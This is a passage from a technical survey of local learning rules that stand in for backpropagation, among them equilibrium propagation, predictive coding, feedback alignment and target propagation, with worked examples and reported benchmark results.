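Contrastive Hebbian learning is an older relative. Researchers developed it for Hopfield networks, whose connections have the same strength in both directions and whose energy contains a term −w·s_i·s_j for each pair of connected units. The network settles twice, once with only the input fixed and once with the output clamped as well. Each weight then changes by

Δw = η · (s_i·s_j when clamped − s_i·s_j when free)

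Contrastive Hebbian learning strengthens connections between units that are active together when the network is given the right answer, and weakens connections between those that are active together when it runs on its own. O'Reilly's account of cortical learning, in which a prediction is followed by the actual outcome, belongs to the same family. In 2003, Xiaohui Xie and Sebastian Seung proved that in a layered network with weak feedback connections, the rule gives the same updates as backpropagation, up to scaling.

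Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio removed most of the restrictions in 2017 with equilibrium propagation. Instead of clamping the output, the program pulls it slightly toward the target, and the result holds for any energy function whose slopes exist and any cost, meaning any measure of how wrong the output is. Let θ stand for the weights, s for the activities, E for the energy and C for the cost. The program adds a small multiple of the cost to the energy:

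F = E(θ, s) + β · C(s)

The number β sets the strength of the pull, or nudge. Call the state in which the activities settle s_β, so that s_0 is the free state, with no nudge. The derivation has four steps:

1. Let G be the value of F at the settled state. Changing β or θ slightly also moves s_β, but at a settled state F is flat with respect to the activities, so that movement has no first-order effect on G. The slope of G with respect to β is therefore just C(s_β), and its slope with respect to θ is just ∂E/∂θ, measured at s_β.
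2. Differentiating G first by β and then by θ gives the same answer as the reverse order.
3. The slope of C(s_β) with respect to θ therefore equals the rate at which ∂E/∂θ changes as β changes.
4. At β = 0, the first of these quantities is the gradient of the cost for the free network, which is what training needs. Two settled states give an estimate of the second:

dC/dθ ≈ (1/β) · [∂E/∂θ at s_β − ∂E/∂θ at s_0]

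For each weight, ∂E/∂θ depends only on the activities of the two units it connects. In a Hopfield network this derivative is −s_i·s_j, and the formula becomes contrastive Hebbian learning with a weak clamp and the update divided by β.

Equilibrium propagation also works with the predictive coding energy. In the running example, the output y is now free to move, and a nudge of 0.1 adds 0.1 × ½(y − 1)² to the energy. The hidden unit settles at 1.0137 with a prediction error of 0.0137, and the output settles at 0.828 with a prediction error of 0.0172. Multiplying each error by the activity in the layer below and dividing by 0.1 gives weight updates of 0.275 and 0.174. The free state contributes nothing to these updates because all its prediction errors are zero.

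These updates are too small because the nudge slightly reduces the error it is meant to measure. Pushing the output away from the target with β = −0.1 makes the updates too large. The hidden unit then settles at 0.981, and the updates are 0.383 and 0.235. The centred scheme averages the two sets of updates and gives 0.329 and 0.204.

| Method, on the two-weight example | Change to w1 | Change to w2 |
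|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.320 | 0.200 |
| Predictive coding, output clamped | 0.195 | 0.134 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.174 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = ±0.1, centred | 0.329 | 0.204 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = 0.01 | 0.315 | 0.197 |
| Equilibrium propagation, β = ±0.01, centred | 0.320 | 0.200 |

Making the nudge ten times weaker cuts the one-sided error about ninefold and the centred error about a hundredfold. As the nudge gets stronger, the output approaches the target and the settled state approaches the clamped state of ordinary predictive coding.

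### Gradient descent by other means

Equilibrium propagation recovers the backpropagation gradient when the nudge is vanishingly weak and the activities have fully settled. Ordinary predictive coding recovers it only under more special conditions. In the running example, the settled energy is 0.0122, which is the loss (0.02) divided by 1 + w2² (1.64). Differentiating this rescaled loss gives the 0.195 and 0.134 found above, with the signs reversed because the weights move downhill. So predictive coding follows the gradient of a rescaled loss whose scale depends on the weights.

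The same thing happens in deep networks without activation functions. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) used this in *μPC* to show when the difference disappears. They studied linear residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input, with weights scaled according to the network's size. As the width grows much larger than the depth, the settled energy converges to the ordinary loss, and predictive coding computes the same gradients as backpropagation. At the start of training, the match was good once the width was about 32 times the depth. In the larger networks it broke down during training, though they kept learning.

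Other researchers make predictive coding converge to backpropagation's gradients by holding every layer's prediction at its forward-pass value while the errors settle. Seely and Gould point out that this takes many steps and is no longer standard predictive coding.

Where the match holds, the weights follow the same path as they would under backpropagation, and the trained network should have the same strengths and faults. Experiments support this. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) compares the two algorithms by training a five-layer convolutional network with each on four image datasets. On CIFAR-10, with mean squared error as the cost, the error rate was 7.8% with equilibrium propagation and 8.0% with backpropagation. With the cross-entropy cost, which penalises the network for giving the right class a low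 probability, the rates were 9.7% and 9.5%. The cost function affected the error rate far more than the learning algorithm did. The shape of the training curves depended on the number of images per update, and did so similarly for both algorithms.

Matching backpropagation's gradient is useful for running gradient descent on unusual hardware, but less welcome to those who hope that predictive coding learns better than backpropagation. In predictive coding, the hidden activities move to values that suit the target before any weights change. Yuhang Song and colleagues named this property prospective configuration and argued that it reduces interference between tasks. Innocenti (2025), in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding*, lists faster learning and better results in online and continual learning among the proposed benefits, but adds that researchers have not observed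 them consistently. A method that reproduces backpropagation's gradient exactly gives up prospective configuration and any benefits that depend on it.

### Why the signal fades with depth

At a true equilibrium, predictive coding loses no more of the error signal than backpropagation. In the example, the hidden error (0.098) is w2 times the output error (0.122), as the chain rule requires. However, equilibrium is hard to reach in a deep network.

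Clamping the output puts all the energy in the last layer, and the error signal moves down one layer per step. Settling is unstable if the steps are too large, so the best results have used small step sizes, such as 0.05. If every weight is 1, the layer just below the output moves by 5% of the output error in the first step. The next layer first moves by 5% of that, or 0.25% of the output error, and the fifth layer down first moves by about 0.00003%. More steps increase these movements, but slowly, and at some depth they fall below the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

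In *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025) found that the early layers of a ten-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with predictive coding held several orders of magnitude less energy than the late ones. The equivalent quantity under backpropagation was spread much more evenly. When they increased the depth from five layers to ten, accuracy rose from 89.4% to 92.2% with backpropagation but fell from 88.0% to 72.8% with predictive coding.

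Innocenti and colleagues also found that, around its lowest point, the energy can curve steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, like a long, narrow valley. The steep directions limit the step size, which makes progress along the shallow ones very slow. The ratio of steepest to shallowest curvature, called the condition number, grows with width, faster with depth, and also during training. The activities can therefore be far from settled even when the slope is small. The starting point can also be bad, because without careful scaling the activities of the forward pass shrink toward zero or explode as layers accumulate.

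Hopfield networks have a similar problem, and they also have to settle before they can give any answer. With the weights of the running example, the output feeds back to the hidden unit, which raises the output again, until h reaches 2.78 and y reaches 2.22 instead of 0.8. Lin, Bal and Sengupta (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Propagation via Intermediate Error Signals for Deep Convolutional CRNNs*, found that an 11-layer network of this kind had a higher training loss than a five-layer one. The nudge at the output barely disturbed the middle layers, so the difference between their free and nudged activities, which drives learning, was almost zero.

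Other local methods also lose accuracy with depth, for reasons that a later section compares.

### Scaling, rebalancing and a running total

Innocenti and colleagues adapted their remedy, μPC, from work on backpropagation. They multiply each layer's weights, in both the forward pass and the energy, by a factor that depends on the network's width and depth, so that the forward pass stays stable at any size. With as many settling steps as hidden layers, they trained fully connected residual networks of up to 128 layers. These reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in five passes through the data, and about 89% in fewer than 15 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The settings that worked for an eight-layer network also worked for 128 layers without further tuning.

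As far as Innocenti and colleagues knew, this was the deepest network anyone had trained with a local algorithm. Random hidden weights do about as well on MNIST, though, so the result shows that learning remained stable through 128 layers but gives little evidence about whether the layers were useful. μPC did not widen the narrow valley. Its main effect seems to be to start the activities close to where they need to end up. When the researchers allowed only one step, accuracy fell, and it fell further in deeper networks, so the activities still need to settle.

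Qi and colleagues addressed the imbalance with two changes. In neuroscience, precision is a weight on each prediction error that reflects how reliable it is. Their "spiking precision" multiplies a layer's errors by one over the step size when the signal first arrives, which cancels the shrinkage, and leaves them unchanged at other times. They also changed the learning phase to compare the settled activities with the original forward predictions. In the running example, this second change would raise the output error used for w2 from 0.122 to 0.2. The program has to store those predictions, which makes the rule somewhat less local.

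| Network, on CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | Predictive coding | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 layers | 89.4% | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| 7 layers | 89.9% | 84.6% | 90.1% |
| 10 layers | 92.2% | 72.8% | 92.1% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a 15-layer network needed both changes, plus a modified form of batch normalisation (which rescales activities using averages over a group of images), to reach 53.0% test accuracy. Backpropagation reached 53.2% and plain predictive coding 22.9%. Spiking precision without the new weight update reached only 18.0%, which suggests that a balanced signal is not enough if the settled activities have drifted far from those the network uses to make predictions. Qi and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached during training for every method, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

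Cédric Goemaere and colleagues adjust the errors during settling instead of the activities. Each layer's activity equals its prediction plus its error, so a program can calculate the activities from the errors. The energy in the running example becomes ½e² + ½(0.2 − 0.8e)², where e is the hidden error, and the solution is again 0.098. According to Kerjan and colleagues, the two problems are equivalent and simulations run more than 100 times faster. The speedup comes from connecting every error directly to the output. But calculating how the output responds to an error deep in the network means applying the chain rule through all the layers above it, which is a backward pass. Error optimisation is therefore a fast way to simulate predictive coding on a digital computer, and it does not show how a local system could settle as quickly.

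The augmented Lagrangian method of Seely and Gould keeps the settling local but changes the state it reaches. Each hidden unit gets a Lagrange multiplier, an extra variable that accumulates the unit's prediction error. The multiplier pushes the unit's activity back toward its predicted value, and a lasting error makes the push grow until the error disappears.

In the running example, let λ be the multiplier. The slope of the new energy with respect to the hidden activity h is 1.64h − 1.8 + λ. With a step size of 0.5 for both h and λ, h first rises to 1.08, as before, and λ rises to 0.04. Over the next two steps, λ rises to 0.077 and 0.105 while h falls to 1.074 and 1.055. They converge to h = 1, its forward-pass value, and λ = 0.16, which is backpropagation's error signal with its sign reversed. The weight updates are 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which match backpropagation exactly.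 Seely and Gould proved that this happens in any linear network if the step sizes are small enough for the process to be stable.

The multipliers also make error signals travel faster. In ordinary predictive coding the error spreads like heat, so reaching twice as many layers takes about four times as many steps. With the multipliers it travels like a wave, so reaching twice as many layers takes twice as many steps. Seely and Gould tested widths and depths from 8 to 128 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, training for one pass through the data with twice as many settling steps as layers. Their method matched backpropagation throughout. On Fashion-MNIST, with 64 layers of 32 units, it reached 75.2%, against 76.2% for backpropagation and 61.7% for ordinary predictive coding.

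The match did not hold in a harder test. With ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.2% with the multipliers, 55.9% with ordinary predictive coding and 90.4% with backpropagation. On Tiny ImageNet the figures were 19.7%, 12.0% and 44.9%. The proof doesn't cover networks with activation functions, and 96 settling steps may have been too few. The method also doubles the memory needed for activities.

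For Hopfield networks, researchers have mostly given the signal shorter routes. E P and Srinivasan (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, added skip connections, which link layers that are not neighbours, and an activation function that caps activities at 6. Their network with 13 sets of weights reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 93.8% for a feedforward version trained with backpropagation. Without skip connections, its loss hardly changed during training. On CIFAR-100 it reached 71.1%, against 75.1% for the feedforward version. The extra layers also helped much less than they did under backpropagation, adding 0.3 points over a five-layer network instead of 2.6.

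Lin and colleagues instead supplied extra error signals to selected middle layers. These signals came either from comparing random projections of the layer's activity with the labels or from the outputs of an already trained "teacher" network. With them, the 11-layer network no longer trained worse than the five-layer one. The approach borrows from methods that give each part of a network its own loss, so the middle layers no longer depend on the final output alone.

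### ImageNet

In June 2026, Kerjan and colleagues, then at the chip company Rain AI, published the largest test of energy-based training on image classification. They trained VGG10, a plain network of eight convolutional and two fully connected layers, on the full ImageNet dataset at 224 × 224 pixels, using the predictive coding energy and the centred form of equilibrium propagation. Earlier predictive coding networks had gone no further than Tiny ImageNet, and equilibrium propagation had reached only a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

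This energy was chosen to separate two explanations for earlier failures. When a simulated Hopfield or resistor network does badly, the cause may be the learning method or the network itself, which has no exact feedforward counterpart. A predictive coding network with no nudge computes exactly what an ordinary feedforward network does, in one forward pass, so if it does worse than the same network trained with backpropagation, the cause must be the training.

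They first used the five-layer network to compare ways of disturbing the output. Clamping, as they define it, moves the output part of the way to the target and holds it there. Nudging adds a cost to the energy and lets the output settle. On CIFAR-100 the two performed about equally. On the 32 × 32 version of ImageNet, nudging with the cross-entropy cost did much better than either clamping or nudging with the mean squared error.

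This is probably because clamping gives no choice of cost function. On the same images, backpropagation's top-1 error was 70.7% with mean squared error and 59.8% with cross-entropy, and equilibrium propagation's was 70.8% and 60.0%. A method that can't use cross-entropy is therefore at a disadvantage on this dataset. Equilibrium propagation lost the benefit of cross-entropy when the nudge was always toward the target. Always nudging away from the target, or choosing the direction at random for each image, worked about as well as the centred scheme.

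Settling took few steps. Each step updated all the even-numbered layers and then all the odd-numbered ones, because updating every layer at once worked badly. Four steps were enough for the five-layer network, and its results barely changed for nudges between 0.0002 and 0.1. The VGG10 experiments used ten steps and a nudge of 0.05. The signal crosses two layers per step, so it needs five steps to reach the input, and the energy stabilised at about the tenth.

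The step size was 1, far larger than the 0.05 common in earlier work, and this probably explains much of the success. At that size, a layer's old activity drops out of the update, and its new activity is the prediction from below plus the error signal from above. In the running example, a nudge of 0.1 first moves the output from 0.8 to 0.82, an error of 0.02. The hidden unit h then moves from 1 to 1.016. Dividing this shift of 0.016 by the nudge gives 0.16, the full backpropagation error signal. Further steps take h to its settled value of 1.0137. With a weak nudge, settling at this step size is close to an ordinary backward pass in which the activities carry the error signals.

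In VGG10, the energy often ended higher than it started instead of falling as in the textbook account, so the nudged state was not a minimum. Equilibrium propagation still works there because its derivation holds at any state where the gradient of the energy is zero.

| VGG10 on ImageNet | Top-1 error | Top-5 error | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35% | 12.20% | 36 hours |
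| Equilibrium propagation, centred | 33.81% | 13.23% | 18 days |
| Equilibrium propagation, random sign | 34.73% | 14.02% | 10 days |

The gap is about 1.5 points in top-1 error and 1 point in top-5. A version with skip connections did about as well, with 33.92% top-1 and 13.32% top-5 error, compared with 32.40% and 12.1% for backpropagation. SoftHebb's top-1 error was 72.7%, though in a smaller network with no feedback. The random-sign scheme needs only one settled state, because the free state contributes nothing to the update in the kind of network it trains, so training takes little more than half as long.

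The experiment shows that equilibrium propagation can train a ten-layer network on a hard task almost as well as backpropagation. Ten layers is still shallow compared with the standard residual network for ImageNet, which has 50. Kerjan and colleagues expect that deep residual networks would do better than VGG10 but take much longer to settle.

### Generating images, and transformers

In October 2026, energy-based training reached competitive quality in image generation. *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026) builds on Energy Matching, in which a network learns to give each image a single number, its potential, which is low for realistic images. To generate an image, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the potential. Finding that direction normally takes a backward pass through the network at every step.

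Gower built a predictive coding network from the same layers and added a weak, constant push on the output unit. When the activities settle, the prediction errors throughout the network equal the gradient of the potential times the strength of the push, so the gradient for the pixels can be read off at the input layer. Converting a network trained with backpropagation to this form hardly changed image quality. On CIFAR-10, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 3.55, against 3.54 for the original network.

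Equilibrium propagation can only adjust where a system settles, but here the goal is to adjust a slope. Gower therefore ties the image to its starting point with a virtual spring. The steeper the slope, the further the spring stretches, so the resting position encodes the slope and equilibrium propagation can train it. The resulting weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to backpropagation's (1 means an identical direction). The fully trained model reached an FID of 3.64, against 3.54 with backpropagation, a difference too small to resolve with this measurement. An earlier generative predictive coding method had an FID of 113 on the same dataset.

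Each result comes from a single run. In the second stage of training, the model learns from images it generates. Gower produced these with an ordinary feedforward copy of the network to save time, though no weight update passed through the copy. The simulation also used the errors as the variables that settle to equilibrium, as Goemaere and colleagues do. The local version of the dynamics has the same equilibria, but Gower did not run it to equilibrium at this scale.

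There is much less evidence on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In a 2026 workshop paper, Høier, Kerjan and Scellier applied equilibrium propagation to one they call the Convergent Energy Transformer. There too, the nudged state need not be a minimum of the energy. Attention, in which a transformer multiplies pairs of activities, is awkward to implement in analog circuits because it is not a fixed weighted sum. Gower removed it, along with group normalisation, and widened the network. This version reached an FID of 3.51, but Gower trained it only with backpropagation.

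### The cost of settling, and the case for analog hardware

On a graphics processor, energy-based training is slower than backpropagation and saves no memory. Each settling step takes roughly as much computation as a pass through the network. The ImageNet run took 12 times as long as backpropagation with the centred scheme, and Gower's training step needed about 16 times as much computation. E P and Srinivasan used 220 steps for every weight update (120 to reach the free state and 50 for each of two nudges), and their 13-layer network needed more than 30 hours for 300 passes through CIFAR-10. It also used 1,612 megabytes of GPU memory, against 1,324 for its backpropagation counterpart. Better code would narrow these gaps (Kerjan and colleagues, for instance, did not compile theirs), but training would still require repeated passes through the network.

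The economic argument is that a physical system settles by itself. Consider a network of resistors with fixed voltages at the input. Currents redistribute until the circuit reaches the state that wastes the least power, and no processor has to simulate the steps. The energy is half the sum, over all resistors, of the conductance g times the squared voltage drop across the resistor. Equilibrium propagation then gives each resistor a rule of its own:

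Δg ∝ (1/β) · [(voltage drop when free)² − (voltage drop when nudged)²]

If nudging the output toward the target makes the voltage across a resistor smaller, its conductance should rise, so measuring that voltage with and without the nudge is enough to determine the update. A resistor also conducts equally well in both directions, so the circuit needs no separate backward path. This symmetry, which comes from the device rather than the algorithm, is the best answer energy-based training offers to the weight transport problem. Training also uses measurements of the actual device rather than a simulation of it.

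Researchers have tried versions of this on networks of adjustable resistors, on memristors (resistors that keep a memory of past current), on elastic networks and on a D-Wave machine, which settles a grid of magnetic spins. Kerjan and colleagues describe all these demonstrations as very small, and none comes near the ImageNet simulation in size. The energy savings that Momeni and colleagues projected for physical systems have not been tested at a useful size.

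The ImageNet result may not transfer to such devices because, as Kerjan and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows whether hardware can efficiently implement the predictive coding energy function. They see their network as a benchmark because it shows that the learning method works on a standard network, so the trouble with simulated resistor or oscillator networks may lie in what those systems can compute and how easily they train. Innocenti suggests that local learning may become practical at scale only on non-digital chips.

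Noise could be the hardest obstacle. Equilibrium propagation is accurate when the nudge is weak, but a weak nudge produces only a tiny difference between two settled states, and the device has to measure it. Gower saw this problem even in simulation. With a nudge 100 times weaker than the one used for training, the cosine similarity to backpropagation's update was 0.77 in the GPU's reduced-precision arithmetic and 1.0000 in double precision, so rounding error alone caused the drop. Analog circuits are usually far less precise than that arithmetic. A stronger nudge makes the difference easier to measure but the update less accurate, although Gower widened the usable range considerably by nudging with a constant force instead of one that weakens as the output approaches the target.

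Circuits that need amplifiers between layers, or a separate feedback path, lose the automatic symmetry of a plain resistor network. If the forward and feedback strengths become unequal, the system may no longer lower any energy, and the derivation of the learning rule no longer applies.

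## Sending the error back by other routes: feedback alignment and target propagation

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation rely on signals travelling down through the same weights that carry them up. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that a network can learn without this match. They replaced the transposed weights on the backward path with a fixed random matrix and kept the rest of backpropagation unchanged. They called the method feedback alignment because the forward weights come to roughly align with the random ones during training.

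### Why a random weight can carry useful blame

In the two-weight network (input 2, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 0.8, target 1), backpropagation multiplies the output error of −0.2 by w2 to get the hidden unit's error signal, −0.16. Feedback alignment multiplies it by a fixed number B instead. With B = 0.5 the signal is −0.1, so a learning rate of 0.1 raises w1 by 0.02, compared with 0.032 under backpropagation. The update to w2 is the same in both methods, because w2 connects directly to the output and its update needs no feedback weight.

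Here B happened to have the same sign as w2. To see what happens in general, let x be the input, η the learning rate and e the target minus the output. At each step:

- w1 changes by η·B·e·x.
- w2 changes by η·e·h, which is η·e·w1·x because h = w1·x.

Multiplying the first change by w1 and the second by B gives the same number, η·B·e·w1·x. For small steps, w1 times its own change is the change in w1²/2. So B·w2 and w1²/2 always change by the same amount, and

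B·w2 − w1²/2 = constant

In the example this quantity is 0.275 before the first step and 0.2748 after it. As w1 moves away from zero, w1²/2 grows, so B·w2 must grow too, which moves w2 in the direction of B's sign. If both weights start near zero, the constant is near zero, and w2 must have the same sign as B once w1 is no longer tiny.

The pull is easier to see when the feedback weight has the wrong sign. With B = −0.5, the first updates lower w1 when they should raise it. With small steps, w1 falls through zero and the loss climbs from 0.02 to about 1.7. Once w1 is negative, the correction to w2 also reverses. Training ends at w1 ≈ −1.21 and w2 ≈ −0.41, which gives the correct output of 1. B stayed fixed, but w2 now has the same sign as B, so the feedback corrects w1 in the right direction.

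This doesn't happen from every starting point. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues mapped the training paths of a similar network with one unit per layer in an earlier version of the work, *Random feedback weights support learning in deep neural networks* (2014). From a small region of starting weights, training reached a solution in which the output weight and B had opposite signs. Starting near zero avoids that region. They also proved a matrix version of the constant for linear networks with one hidden layer. Robertson and Koyejo derived a related conservation law in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks* (2023) and used it to explain how the feedback stays aligned with the gradient.

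With many units, the feedback signal doesn't have to equal backpropagation's. The angle between the two only has to be less than 90 degrees on average, because a small step in that direction still reduces the loss. Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle in a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. It started at about 90 degrees, as expected of a random signal, and soon shrank, though never to zero. The loss fell as fast as with backpropagation. They also split training into phases to show how information about B reaches the output weights. Training only the hidden weights writes information about B into them. Training only the output weights then copies some of it into the output weights, because their updates depend on the hidden activities. After that, errors sent through B train the hidden weights effectively.

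On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had an average test error of 2.1% with feedback alignment and 2.4% with backpropagation. MNIST is a weak test of learning in hidden layers, so a function-fitting task provides more convincing evidence. On that task, adding a layer improved the results of both methods, and a control with the first layer frozen confirmed that the lower weights were contributing.

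### Skipping the layers in between

Feedback alignment still passes the error down one layer at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error straight to every hidden layer, each through its own fixed random matrix. For a network with two hidden layers, let W2 and W3 be the weights into the second hidden layer and the output, e the output error (now output minus target), f′(a) the slope of the activation function at each unit, and ⊙ multiplication unit by unit. The error signals δ are:

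| Method | Second hidden layer, δ2 | First hidden layer, δ1 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | (W3ᵀe) ⊙ f′(a2) | (W2ᵀδ2) ⊙ f′(a1) |
| Feedback alignment | (B2e) ⊙ f′(a2) | (B1δ2) ⊙ f′(a1) |
| Direct feedback alignment | (B2e) ⊙ f′(a2) | (B1e) ⊙ f′(a1) |

The weight updates then follow from the error signals as in backpropagation. The formula for δ1 omits δ2 only in the last row, so that method can update all the hidden layers at the same time.

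Nøkland trained the same networks with all three methods and reported these test errors:

| Network | Backpropagation | Feedback alignment | Direct feedback alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 800 units, MNIST | 1.60% | 1.64% | 1.74% |
| 3 layers of 1,000 units, CIFAR-10 | 45.1% | 47.0% | 47.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 22.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 51.7% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

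Direct feedback alignment also trained a network with 100 hidden layers to a 3.9% error on MNIST, using a simple choice of starting weights with which the other two methods failed to converge. Nøkland pointed out that backpropagation can train networks that deep if the starting weights are chosen properly.

He also noted that if the layers above a hidden layer are frozen, training that layer with backpropagation reduces the loss, but training it with random feedback doesn't. Backpropagation computes the error signal from the network's current weights, so it doesn't need the other layers to change, as random feedback does.

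This helps explain why the gap is larger for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer uses one small set of weights at every position in the image, so those weights can't freely align with an arbitrary random matrix. *Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation and reports an extreme case of the failure. On CIFAR-100, direct feedback alignment left the convolutional network VGG-16 at 1% accuracy, no better than guessing, while backpropagation reached 70%.

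### In what sense these methods are local

Both kinds of feedback alignment remove weight transport, and the direct kind also removes backwards locking. But every layer still has to wait for the output error and keep its activities in memory until the error arrives. Nøkland called the error signal "almost local", which is fair if a value broadcast from the output counts as available at the synapse.

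Whether weight transport violates locality also depends on what counts as local. *Weight Feedback Computes the Jacobian Transpose Locally in Modern Deep Networks* (2026) keeps the transposed weights and points out that the exact backward signal through a normalised layer is a product of three quantities available at that layer: the slope of the activation function, the scale of the normalisation (held fixed during the backward pass) and the layer's own weights. Each step of the backward signal is therefore local on a chip that can read a connection in both directions, but not for a one-way synapse.

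### A coarser broadcast

The output error has only as many components as the network has outputs, ten for CIFAR-10, so some researchers have asked how little feedback is enough. Hanut and Kadmon (2025), in *Training Large Neural Networks With Low-Dimensional Error Feedback*, proposed a version of feedback alignment based on the idea that tasks with few outputs need only low-dimensional error signals.

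Error diffusion, which Isamu Kaneko proposed around 2000, has no feedback matrix at all. The original version was for tasks with two classes and sends every hidden unit the same error. *Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Sakana AI, extends it to more classes by giving each hidden unit the error of just one output. With ten classes, units 3, 13, 23 and so on receive the error for class 3. The networks also obey Dale's principle, the biological rule that a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits all of them. Each layer has an excitatory and an inhibitory stream, and no weight may be negative, which takes about four times as many weights.

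The method reached 96.7% on MNIST and 61.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.6% and 69.1% for direct feedback alignment without the sign constraint. Neither of the method's scores is strong evidence that its hidden layers learned much. Networks with random hidden weights usually score higher on MNIST, and a single layer of random convolutional weights scored 63.9% on CIFAR-10 in the SoftHebb comparison, although that layer did not have to satisfy Dale's principle.

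Training was also fragile in ways that did not show up on MNIST. Subtracting each class's average error over the batch changed the MNIST score by 0.3 points, but without it the CIFAR-10 network scored 13.8%. The subtraction probably matters because each image belongs to one class and not to the other nine, so the raw errors mostly push the units' activity down.

Error diffusion did better at reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. It averaged 5,494 points on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, against 3,520 for backpropagation, and the two scored about the same on Ant, a simulated walking task. On Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it scored 20.9, against 27.0 for backpropagation and 19.8 for direct feedback alignment. Yamada and colleagues suggest that separate excitatory and inhibitory streams could help people trace a mistake to a feature that one stream amplified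 or the other failed to suppress, but they haven't tested this.

### Sending down targets

Target propagation gives each layer a target activity instead of an error signal. The layer changes its own weights to bring its activity closer to the target, so the loss is local even though the targets come from the output. A second set of weights, running downward, learns to invert each layer by mapping an activity above to the activity below that would have produced it.

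In the running example, a perfect inverse divides by 0.8, so an output of 1 needs a hidden activity of 1.25, and w1 changes to move the hidden unit from 1 toward 1.25. But learned inverses are never perfect. Suppose the downward path multiplies by 1.1 instead of 1.25, and the output of 0.8 was already correct. The hidden unit would then get a target of 0.88, and training would move it away from 1, making the output wrong.

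Difference target propagation, which Dong-Hyun Lee and colleagues introduced in 2014, cancels this mistake. It sends both the output's target and its actual value down the same path and uses only the difference:

target for h = h + g(target for y) − g(y)

The function g is the downward path. If the output is correct, the two g terms cancel and the hidden unit's target equals its current activity. With a desired output of 1, the hidden target is 1 + 1.1 − 0.88 = 1.22.

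Ernoult, Normandin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Scaling Difference Target Propagation by Learning Backprop Targets*, trained the downward path to match the transposed Jacobian instead of an inverse. The Jacobian is the table of how much each unit above changes when each unit below does, and in the running example it is the single number 0.8. A downward path that multiplies by 0.8 gives a hidden target of 1 + 0.8 − 0.64 = 1.16, which is 0.16 above the current activity, and this difference is backpropagation's error signal. So target propagation, like the energy-based methods, can be made to reproduce backpropagation, here because the downward weights learn the values that backpropagation would have copied.

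### Feedback that learns

*Dendritic Localized Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to predictive coding. Its model neuron is based on the pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex. One set of branches receives the prediction from below, another receives the expected value from above, and the cell body compares them. The activities settle as in predictive coding, except that errors travel down through separate trainable weights Θ instead of the transposed forward weights.

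They compared Dendritic Localized Learning with other methods on the same small convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation reached 75.1%, predictive coding 72.9%, Dendritic Localized Learning 70.9%, feedback alignment 59.6% and difference target propagation 50.9%. The figures for the rival methods may be too low. Equilibrium propagation scored 10.3%, about chance level, although Kerjan and colleagues have trained a five-layer network with it to about 92%. Feedback alignment trailed backpropagation by 15.5 points here, but by only 3.6 in a small convolutional network that Caillon and colleagues trained.

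It's also unclear how much training Θ contributes. Freezing Θ at random values lowered the CIFAR-10 score by only a point, to 69.9%. The update rule as printed has no term that draws Θ toward the forward weights, and once the activities have settled, the rule can only shrink Θ. Yet on predicting the next character in the Harry Potter books, the recurrent network failed to learn with Θ frozen and reached 33.7% with Θ trained, compared with 51.9% for backpropagation.

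Caillon and colleagues gave the feedback matrices an explicit goal. In their method, GrAPE (Gradient-Aligned Projected Error), each matrix learns to point in the same direction as the true Jacobian from its layer to the output. Measuring the whole Jacobian would take one run for every hidden unit, so the method estimates it from one random disturbance:

1. Add small random changes p to a layer's activities and calculate the resulting change in the output, alongside the ordinary forward pass.
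2. Multiply the change in the output by p. If each entry of p has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the result equals the Jacobian on average.
3. Turn the feedback matrix slightly toward this estimate, then use it as in direct feedback alignment.

In the running example, p = 0.5 changes the output at a rate of 0.4, which gives an estimate of 0.2, while p = 1.5 gives an estimate of 1.8. Individual estimates are poor, but their average over many draws is 0.8, the true value. Caillon and colleagues proved that the expected cosine similarity between the estimate and the true Jacobian is always positive. But the guaranteed minimum shrinks as layers widen, and for a layer of 1,000 units it is at most about 0.025.

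They also added one ordinary backpropagation step per epoch (one pass through the training data), on a single batch of examples, and it turned out to matter more than the learned feedback in some networks:

| Training method | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 accuracy | ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 accuracy | Transformer, WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 70.3% | 71.4% | 29.8 |
| Direct feedback alignment | 1.0% | 24.3% | 52.0 |
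| GrAPE | 32.4% | 29.3% | 42.3 |
| Direct feedback alignment, one backpropagation step per epoch | 29.4% | 62.4% | 42.7 |
| GrAPE, one backpropagation step per epoch | 56.9% | 66.9% | 33.1 |

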